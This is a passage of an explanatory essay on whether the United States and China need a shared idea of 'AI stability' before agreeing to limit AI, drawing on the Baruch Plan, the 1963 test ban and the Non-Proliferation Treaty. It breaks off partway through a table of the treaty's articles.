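# Preconditions for multilateral AI agreements: a shared idea of AI stability and the case for collective restraint

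## What powers must share before they can agree to limit AI

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would be a form of arms control, which is any agreement or tacit practice by which rivals limit the development, numbers, deployment or use of a weapon or technology. The signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, capped their fleets, largely to avoid a costly race in warships. Proposed limits on AI range from rules on autonomous weapons to a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The more ambitious proposals would require at least the United States and China to hold back at the same time.

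According to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, arms control is the exception, and states mostly compete in military technology without formal or informal limits. Limits are most useful when rivalry is intense, but that is also when trust is hardest to build. Anyone who wants an AI agreement therefore has to decide whether to press for a treaty now or first work on the conditions that would make one possible.

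In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, compare two attempts to control nuclear technology. This account follows the summary by the peace researcher Hatz in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, was more successful. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both found it in their interest to keep more states from getting the bomb. They think a similar basis for a multilateral AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding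 of "AI stability" and of the benefits of collective restraint, in which each of the main rivals holds back on the understanding that the others do the same.

The claim combines two beliefs that governments may not hold together, since two governments might agree on what a safe relationship would look like while each still expects to do better by racing. The nuclear precedent also supports the claim less directly than it first seems to. By the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers were physically vulnerable to each other's weapons, whatever theory of stability their leaders held. They also shared an interest in limiting other states' weapons, whereas an AI agreement of the kind now under discussion would have to limit the leading powers themselves.

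### Stability between enemies

In 1950s America, people who worked on disarmament and people who worked on military strategy mostly saw their work as separate, if not opposed. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin rejected that view in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), where they called "the recognition of the common interest" between potential enemies the essential feature of arms control. This was a strong claim, as the political scientist Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991). Even hardened cold warriors granted that Washington and Moscow had some common interests, but Schelling and Halperin located such interests in military policy itself, where the conflict seemed sharpest. Both sides had an interest in avoiding a war that both could lose.

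Nuclear strategists worried most about a war that neither side wanted. Suppose two states keep their bombers on open airfields. Whichever attacks first can destroy the other's planes on the ground, so in a crisis each has a reason to attack even if both would prefer peace. The remedy is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea provide it because they would survive a raid on every base at home. Once both sides have this capability and neither can shield its cities, each can do the other unacceptable harm. This condition is called mutual vulnerability, and the United States and the Soviet Union lived with it for much of the Cold War.

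Strategists call the resulting condition strategic stability. One part is crisis stability, in which no rival has a strong incentive to strike first. Hidden submarines support it, while bombers on open airfields undermine it. The other part is arms-race stability, in which no rival has a strong incentive to build up quickly. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little by matching every new missile on the other side. A state that takes this reasoning seriously should want its enemy's forces to be safe from attack, and so its own population to be exposed. Jervis says early writers on arms control rarely spelled out this awkward corollary.

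Even without a crisis, rivals can frighten each other into arming. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

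AI stability would be a condition in which no power feels driven to attack a rival's AI programme or to race dangerously. Specialists disagree about what would produce it, even within a single volume, so two governments that studied that volume together would not find one shared idea of AI stability in it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses a race towards AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. Sarah Kreps most fears a long period before such AI arrives, when governments must guess at each other's progress, and she suggests that a faster and more transparent race might steady relations. Miles Brundage regards speed as the danger, because rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Karl Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts, since fear that a rival is close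 to a disarming capability could prompt an attack even if the capability is a fantasy.

Powers may not need a shared definition of AI stability before they agree to limit AI. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Gavin (2026) finds that nuclear strategists never settled on a clear definition of strategic stability, although its core, mutual vulnerability, was easy to understand. He also doubts that stability came before political accommodation. In his account, Washington and Moscow reached an understanding over Europe in 1963, while the United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority. The Americans would keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear force, and the Soviets would stop pressing their demands on West Berlin. Gavin concludes that political accommodation had to come before limits on technology.

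Jervis leaned toward the same view in 1991. He held that wars come mainly from conflicts of political interest, and he credited then-recent progress in arms control more to change inside the Soviet Union than to clever ideas or shifts in the balance of power. If Gavin and Jervis are right, the United States and China first need some settlement of their main quarrels, and a shared theory of AI stability matters less. This view competes with the RAND claim, since both draw on the same period of Cold War history.

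### Two reasons to race

Suppose two powers must each choose between holding back and racing to build more capable AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the other does, because it wins the lead if the rival holds back and avoids falling behind if the rival races. So both race, and end up worse off than if both had held back.

In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side does best by holding back if the other does too. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they stay at their posts and trap a stag. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so the only reason to leave is the fear that someone else will leave first.

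Whether powers recognise the gains from restraint depends on which game they are playing, or think they are playing. A government that expects lasting dominance from winning the race is in something like a prisoner's dilemma, while one that expects an uncontrolled race to end badly even for the winner may be in a stag hunt. Planners can also miss the gains altogether. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, then recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

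Assurance means confidence that the other side will cooperate, and it can fail even when everyone wants the stag. A hunter may suspect that a companion has misunderstood the plan or cannot resist a rabbit. If he says so, the others begin to doubt him too. Jervis adds that leaders, unlike hunters, have successors. Even leaders who sincerely want to keep an agreement cannot bind those successors, so a rival has to plan for them as well.

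The two failures look the same from outside, because everyone races in both, but they need different remedies. In a stag hunt, inspections and reliable communication help a great deal, because a power that is confident its rival will hold back has no wish to race. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, that confidence does not help, because a power can take the lead by racing while its rival holds back. Negotiators then have to change the payoffs, by making joint restraint more attractive or by making cheating or an all-out race less attractive.

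Repetition can also help. Jervis argues that a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end comes to resemble a stag hunt, because each player would give up the power to cheat if the others did too. This holds only if the loser of one round can play in the next, and people who think the first power to build superintelligence would gain a permanent lead doubt that the loser could.

The stake Jervis weighs most heavily is how badly a state would be hurt if it were exploited, that is, if it held back while the other side did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. He cites the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time. Supporters thought that if the Soviets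 got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

These games leave out a good deal. In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, Wagner argued that both are usually inadequate models of the problem, and that theorists need better accounts of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. Real powers also negotiate terms and change their minds, and they may disagree about which game they are in. If an American government saw a stag hunt and a Chinese government saw a prisoner's dilemma (or the reverse), the one that saw a stag hunt would have good reason for caution even if it sincerely wanted to stop.

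### Four questions for the historical cases

To test the RAND claim against past negotiations, one has to break it into things that a historian could look for in the record:

1. Did the powers agree on the danger?
2. Did they share an idea of a stable relationship?
3. Did each think joint restraint better than racing, on terms that did not lock it into second place?
4. Could each check the other at a bearable cost?

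Powers have not yet met even the least demanding of these conditions for AI, which is agreeing on the danger. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 made clear what an atomic bomb could do, but several of the works that Hatz reviews note that no comparable consensus exists on the risks of AI.

Governments that fear the same thing can still disagree about what would make them safe. Two governments may both dread nuclear war, but if one seeks safety in parity and the other in superiority, each will see the other's idea of a stable balance as a threat.

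Before powers can agree to limit AI, each must prefer restraint to racing and consider the terms fair. According to CNAS, a state's interest in arms control depends on how it weighs its wish to keep a weapon against its wish to deny that weapon to its adversaries. A proposal that freezes one side's lead satisfies both wishes for the leader and neither for the follower. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that nobody should expect a rival to find such terms fair. This condition will be hard to meet in AI for as long as one power believes it is ahead and the other believes it can catch up.

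Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement. A satellite that photographs missile silos, for example, lets one side count the other's launchers without entering its territory. According to Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), cooperation depends partly on being able to tell it from defection. Verification costs money and can also create a security risk, because, as CNAS notes, the openness that reassures a rival can show it where to attack. In the volume with Kreps and Brundage, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control on these grounds. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Formal inspection is not always necessary, though, and CNAS points to cases in which states have relied on their own intelligence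 services.

The timing of the answers matters as much as the answers themselves, because a shared understanding supports the RAND claim only if it came before the agreement. If leaders acquired it while bargaining, talks can usefully start without it, and waiting for it would be a mistake. If they signed without ever having it, it was not a precondition. On Gavin's reading, for example, rivals who had settled their main political quarrel might reach an agreement with several of the four answers still "no".

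### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for policy to rest on the comparison. The bomb dominates the politics of nuclear fission, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is general-purpose, with uses across the economy and in many military tasks that involve no weapon.

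Nuclear technology also depends on plutonium and enriched uranium, which are scarce enough for a group of suppliers to withhold. Horowitz and Kahn see no equivalent in AI. Advanced chips come closest, since a handful of firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate their production. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China, Chinese firms have strong incentives to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. Trained models are software, so anyone who has a copy can make more.

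Finally, Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no threshold comparable to acquiring a nuclear weapon. Even a crude old bomb changes a state's standing in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually, more like that of engines or electricity. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, which manage the safe use of things that many people already have.

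Hatz accepts most of these differences but disputes the conclusions drawn from them. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to inform AI governance, and found that scholars often use it for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear strategy gives them a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence. The radical plans of the 1940s make it easier to discuss equally radical plans today. Scholars also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, many of the works examine proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but few suggest that the agency could be copied directly. Her sample is skewed because she selected works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case. It is good evidence of how scholars use the comparison, but weaker evidence that the comparison will help governments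 make better choices.

Part of the disagreement disappears once the kind of AI is specified. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. AI that poses minimal risks may suit the looser arrangements used for the internet. The largest training projects could fit the first description, and so suit a nuclear-style agreement, even if nearly all everyday AI does not. Baker, in a work included in Hatz's review, similarly argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying some nuclear treaties, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips.

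Horowitz and Kahn aim mainly at non-proliferation, the attempt to keep a technology out of other hands, and their argument about inputs is strong there. It has less force against RAND, which uses nuclear history as a caution and predicts that agreement will be difficult. Their argument about thresholds does apply to RAND's claim. Nuclear rivals could in principle stop building because a modest number of weapons that would survive an attack made a state hard to threaten, even if its enemy had many more. If the value of AI rises by degrees, there is no obvious level at which a power that is behind today could safely stop. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, which they call ambiguous and unproven, might introduce a threshold by giving its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. But that threshold would have the opposite effect from the nuclear one, because a state that came second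 could not make itself safe by building its own, as a state that came second to the bomb could.

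## The Baruch Plan, 1946

The first attempt to bring the atomic bomb under international control began within months of Hiroshima. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the problem, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. The United States, the only country with the bomb, then had to decide what to propose.

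### Owning the dangerous plants

The American secretary of state gave the question to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, supplied most of the technical ideas. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It began with the obvious plan of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check, and concluded that this would not work.

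A country that produces atomic power has already done much of the work of making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what lawful plants were really for. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium-enrichment plant. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists in a foreign country. They could still miss a secret factory that worked on a principle unknown to them.

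The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under its licence, such as making radioactive tracers for research. This would make verification much easier, because any uranium mine not run by the authority would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the ore was for.

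The authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would give its rivals a clear warning, and they could seize the plants in their own countries and arm too. This was an early idea of strategic stability, in which each power would be safe because all were about equally far from a bomb.

Part of the design relied on Oppenheimer's belief that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by adding an isotope that made it very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and they turned out to be right (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

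The consultants left open when the United States would give up its bombs, which was the question that mattered most to other governments. Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage. But the plan did not require it to stop when the authority began work, and the committee left the date to the American government.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

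President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, the consultants had avoided discussing enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

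Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council voted for punishment. But Baruch had praised the clause removing the veto so loudly at home that he could not easily drop it.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft treaty that banned the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In July Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Baruch said in October that the United States would not give up the bomb until it knew that no other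 country could make one.

At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In 1948 most members backed an American proposal to suspend the commission's work. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

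### How the sequence looked from Moscow

Both American documents put control of raw materials near the start and American disarmament near the end. For the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, the steps would have run roughly like this:

1. The authority's geologists enter the Soviet Union and find out how much uranium and thorium it has. American bomb plants keep running.
2. The authority takes control of uranium and thorium everywhere. The Soviet bomb programme loses its lawful supply, while the United States still has finished bombs.
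3. The United States hands over technical knowledge and plants in stages, as the authority becomes ready for them.
4. Once the whole system is in effective operation, with punishments in place, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock.

If everyone completed all four steps, the American lead would largely disappear, but Soviet leaders had to consider what would happen if the process stopped after the second. Congress might refuse to go on, or the Americans might declare that the controls were not yet adequate. The United States would still have its bombs, along with a survey of Soviet deposits and facilities that could help it choose targets. The Soviet Union would have halted its own programme and received nothing in return. If Soviet leaders walked out instead, they could face punishment they could not veto.

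The Soviets did not expect an international control body to be neutral, since the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any controlling organisation would "in reality" probably be American. Zaidi and Dafoe call the American ability to abandon the process halfway, with little to lose, a "hidden U.S. veto".

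Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States held bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Wallace complained that Washington was asking to see both Soviet cards before deciding whether to keep playing. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

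The bias predated Baruch. Barnard and colleagues had written that, among other things, if a good plan collapsed, it should leave a country such as the United States in "a relatively secure position, compared to any other nation". They also assured readers that a breakdown during the transition would leave the United States well placed in atomic weapons. That assurance helped make the plan acceptable in Washington, but Soviet leaders had reason to fear the advantage it described.

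Gromyko's proposal had the opposite fault. The Americans would have destroyed their bombs within three months, with few ways to check whether anyone was secretly building more, while the Soviet Union kept a much larger army in Europe. The details of the Baruch Plan add precision to the lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues draw from it. The plan's final arrangement was fairly equal, but the order of its steps threatened to lock in the American lead. A fair plan has to leave each side reasonably safe at every point where the other might quit.

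### Would a fairer plan have succeeded?

The sequence explains why Soviet leaders disliked this plan, but they might have rejected a better plan too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, from the last months of 1946. In October Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Molotov proposed adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies inside the Security Council system, and Stalin approved within two days.

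Holloway is sceptical of this apparent movement towards the American view, because attention to the negotiating position did not mean that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and for that he needed a reasonable-sounding alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

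The crash programme is stronger evidence than Gromyko's recollection, but neither is enough to establish what Stalin would have done if offered different terms. Most of the cables date from after the two sides had taken their positions, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Still, no document in Holloway's collection shows Stalin considering whether to give up the bomb.

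American secrecy made a generous offer less likely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he was secretly trying to gain control of the world's uranium. Few people knew enough to challenge him. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Officials who expected a long monopoly saw little reason to make concessions for an agreement. They also did not know how strong their own position was. In January 1946 American planners drew up a war plan calling for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, when the country had only a handful.

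Domestic politics explains Baruch's appointment and the prominence of the veto, but explains the sequence less well, since the consultants had already put raw materials first. Distrust between the two governments mattered more. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, and quarrels over eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey convinced Truman by mid-1946 that concessions would not work. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that from then on the American administration negotiated only for propaganda, and that the Soviet government had similar motives. Baruch and his advisers were content with no deal because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades.

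Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. They doubt that better-informed or more orderly policymaking would have saved the plan. Success would have required a very different world, such as one in which the Soviet Union accepted a junior role or the two countries were equal in both nuclear and conventional power. Their judgement about the combined causes is persuasive, although it rests on a single case and leaves open how much each cause mattered. The unequal sequence and Stalin's determination to have the bomb look the most important, and they were connected, because a government without the bomb had good reason to keep working on one while its rival could leave the agreement and keep its monopoly.

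### Missing understanding or conflicting interests

Both governments appeared to agree about the danger of atomic weapons. Gromyko's draft treated a violation as a crime against humanity, and Baruch told the commission that it had to choose between world peace and world destruction. But both governments were much less worried about an arms race. Stalin does not appear to have feared one and thought he could catch up, while most American officials were confident they would win. So neither government believed it would gain more from collective restraint than from building bombs.

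The United States and the Soviet Union were not equally vulnerable either. American bombers could threaten Soviet cities, at least in principle, while no Soviet atomic weapon could reach the United States. Soviet divisions could overrun much of Europe, and many American officials saw the bomb as a counter to them. The two sides were also at an impasse over verification. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have been thorough enough for the Americans without the Soviet leadership seeing it as a threat to its existence.

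All of this fits the RAND claim, but it does not show that the lack of a shared idea of stability caused the failure. If Truman and Stalin had both accepted the later theory of second-strike stability, Stalin would have had one more reason to build atomic weapons, because he had none with which to retaliate. They could have shared a theory of stability and still wanted incompatible things. Their disagreement over what a safe balance would look like mostly reflected their unequal positions. Boudreaux and colleagues credit the later Non-Proliferation Treaty to mutual vulnerability, which arose only because the Soviet Union built the weapons that the Baruch Plan would have denied it.

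The belief about joint restraint is more likely to have been a cause. If American leaders had accepted the four-year estimate, they would have seen less value in a monopoly and found a fairer sequence more attractive. Even then, they would have needed Stalin's cooperation.

### Radical proposals in a crisis

The same history also gives some reason for hope. Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the discussion got as far as it did. The United States, the only country with the bomb, formally proposed to hand the technology to an international body, on terms far more intrusive than anything in the UN Charter. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the recent experience of a terrible war, the creation of other international institutions and an energetic campaign by scientists. In Britain, *The Spectator* (1946) calmly explained that every state would have to surrender sovereign rights to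 the new body. Even the isolationist *New York Daily News* called Baruch's plan the best available if there had to be one, according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

Public support was weaker than such reactions suggest. In September 1945 surveys, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent expected other countries to have one soon. Some officials backed international control because it was popular and they could blame Moscow if it failed. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself was urging the American delegation to withdraw from the talks.

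The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, warns against the simple story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority, and states eventually adopted the controls they would accept rather than the most foolproof ones. The crisis of 1945 made an extraordinary proposal respectable, and some researchers have since revived the idea of international control for emerging technologies. But Americans could easily support the plan in 1946 because it would not have required them to give up any bombs until much later.

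## The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1963–1968

In August 1963, seventeen years after Baruch's speech, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had also spent years discussing a ban on underground tests but failed to agree, most visibly on how often foreign inspectors could visit Soviet territory. Moscow had offered two or three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven.

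Public alarm about radioactive fallout had led the governments to negotiate. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The three powers held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). They paused testing in late 1958 while negotiators met in Geneva, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks.

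### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Instruments can detect an explosion in the air by its sound waves, radio signals and drifting debris, but a well-buried one gives off only seismic waves, as an earthquake does. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether instruments could tell the two apart. They had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, a small American test in Nevada with the force of 1,700 tons of TNT.

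The only method they accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, while an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. The method fails when the signal is too weak to stand out from background noise. Western experts also worried that a government running its own stations could make an explosion look like an earthquake by swapping a few wires.

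The experts recommended at least 160 monitoring posts on land, which they thought could identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. American confidence in this estimate soon fell. New tests in Nevada suggested that the threshold was nearer 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton bomb. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, which would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

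Much of this turned out to be too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, put the true number of Romney's ambiguous earthquakes at approximately zero. They find that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the global network. Latter's cavity was sound in theory but hard to dig. An American project planned to build one for $3.2 million, to hold an explosion of only a tenth of a kiloton. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.

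Negotiators in 1963 did not have these later findings, and some of the doubts were reasonable. When the United States exploded a bomb 350 metres under New Mexico in 1961, seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres. Nobody can dig that deep, so anyone relying on that estimate would have mistaken the explosion for an earthquake.

### Three inspections or seven

Inspectors were supposed to visit the sites of events that instruments could not identify, study the rocks and drill for radioactivity. The Americans first asked for about 20 visits a year, to sample the unidentified events. They lowered this to between eight and ten in 1962, and to seven in April 1963. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. The Soviets cut the number they would accept from three to none in late 1961, then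 raised it to two or three in December 1962.

The gap between three and seven inspections mattered. By August 1962, American data suggested that 10 to 15 larger seismic events a year in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. Suppose there are 15, three of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they get there. Three inspections would catch at least one of the tests about half the time, and seven would do so nearly nine times in ten. But an even chance of public exposure might be enough to deter a government. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither inspection figure came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

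A misunderstanding over the number of inspections made compromise harder. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two informal conversations in 1962 between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, while the Soviets reported an offer of two to four. So when Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that December, he presented the number of inspections he offered as an acceptance of American terms, then learned that the Americans wanted more.

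A compromise of five inspections would probably not have helped. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and he later wrote that they would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position". If he feared exposing that weakness, one inspection would have been almost as bad as seven. He had some grounds for suspicion, since the Eisenhower administration had hoped that inspection would help open up Soviet society. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, distrusted any ban on underground tests. Richards and Zavales doubt that a full ban would have passed even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

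Later events support Daley's reading. In July 1965 an internal paper by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) noted that, because detection had improved, three inspections a year would now be as effective as seven would have been in 1963. The American technical reason for insisting on seven had therefore disappeared within about two years, but there was still no deal. The Soviets had withdrawn their offer after signing the 1963 treaty, and the Joint Chiefs now argued that a few inspections would make little difference, because nobody would ask to inspect a test that had gone undetected.

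### A ban without inspectors

The solution was to ban only the tests that each side could monitor for itself. The United States had proposed this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev had refused because American underground testing would continue. He changed his mind on 2 July 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis and a few weeks after a conciliatory speech by Kennedy. When the American and British delegations reached Moscow, he ruled out even one inspection, suggesting that the Americans could not be trusted to keep a promise not to spy. The negotiators agreed on the partial ban in ten days.

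The treaty created no inspectorate or control commission. It also banned any underground explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, and it let a party withdraw at three months' notice. National monitoring was imperfect even for the banned environments. A Pentagon panel had warned in 1962 that tests in outer space or inland waters would be difficult to detect, and the governments accepted that risk.

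Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for the treaty by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty sharply reduced fallout, although France and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, think this success weakened the pressure for a full ban because it removed the most visible part of the arms race.

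Washington and Moscow signed the test ban in 1963 without a shared idea of a stable balance. In April of that year the Joint Chiefs wanted tests in all environments so that the United States could "achieve or maintain superiority". The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin had justified his country's tests in 1961 by saying that the Americans were ahead. The two governments agreed more narrowly that fallout and the risk of another Cuban missile crisis were bad for both. They also had reasons to hope that the treaty would make it harder for other countries to get the bomb.

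### Whose bomb each side feared

In March 1963 Kennedy said that as many as 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reproduces a forecast in which Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight countries that might get them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China worried Washington most. Officials considered military action against its programme, and Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviets might join in. Khrushchev was unresponsive, and argued that China would be "more restrained" once it had the bomb. China tested one in October 1964.

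The Soviets were much more afraid of a West German bomb. The Multilateral Force was an American plan for a nuclear-armed fleet that European members of NATO would help to run. The Americans intended the fleet to satisfy West Germany without giving it a bomb of its own, but the Soviets saw it as the first step towards one. In August 1962 Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, suggested to the Soviet ambassador that although their governments disagreed about which countries were most dangerous, both would be better off if none of those countries got nuclear weapons.

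Rusk had described the common interest accurately, but for four years it was not enough to produce an agreement. When he raised a ban on transferring nuclear weapons with his allies in December 1962, Britain agreed, while France and West Germany had reservations. The Soviets replied that NATO's own plans contradicted the idea. President Johnson tried again in 1964. Fisher (1968), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalls a proposal that states should not transfer nuclear weapons to the "national control" of countries without them. The word "national" left room for a fleet under joint NATO control, and the Soviets wanted that loophole closed.

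The two governments agreed on wording in late 1966, once Washington stopped pressing for the fleet. The treaty would ban transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, including an alliance. American bombs could stay in West Germany as long as Americans kept control of them. In August 1967 the American and Soviet delegates, who jointly chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, presented identical drafts with the article on inspections left blank.

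States without nuclear weapons then obtained stronger language on civilian nuclear energy and disarmament, and a conference every five years to review progress. Several did not want to give up the bomb forever based on a deal between the superpowers, so the treaty would run for 25 years before its members decided whether to extend it. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. In 1995 the members made it permanent.

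### The terms of the bargain

The treaty divides the world by date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Everyone else can join only as a non-nuclear state. These are the main articles:

| Article | What it requires | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
| I | Do not give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and do not help a non-nuclear state to get them | The five nuclear-weapon states |
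| II | Do not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | All other members |
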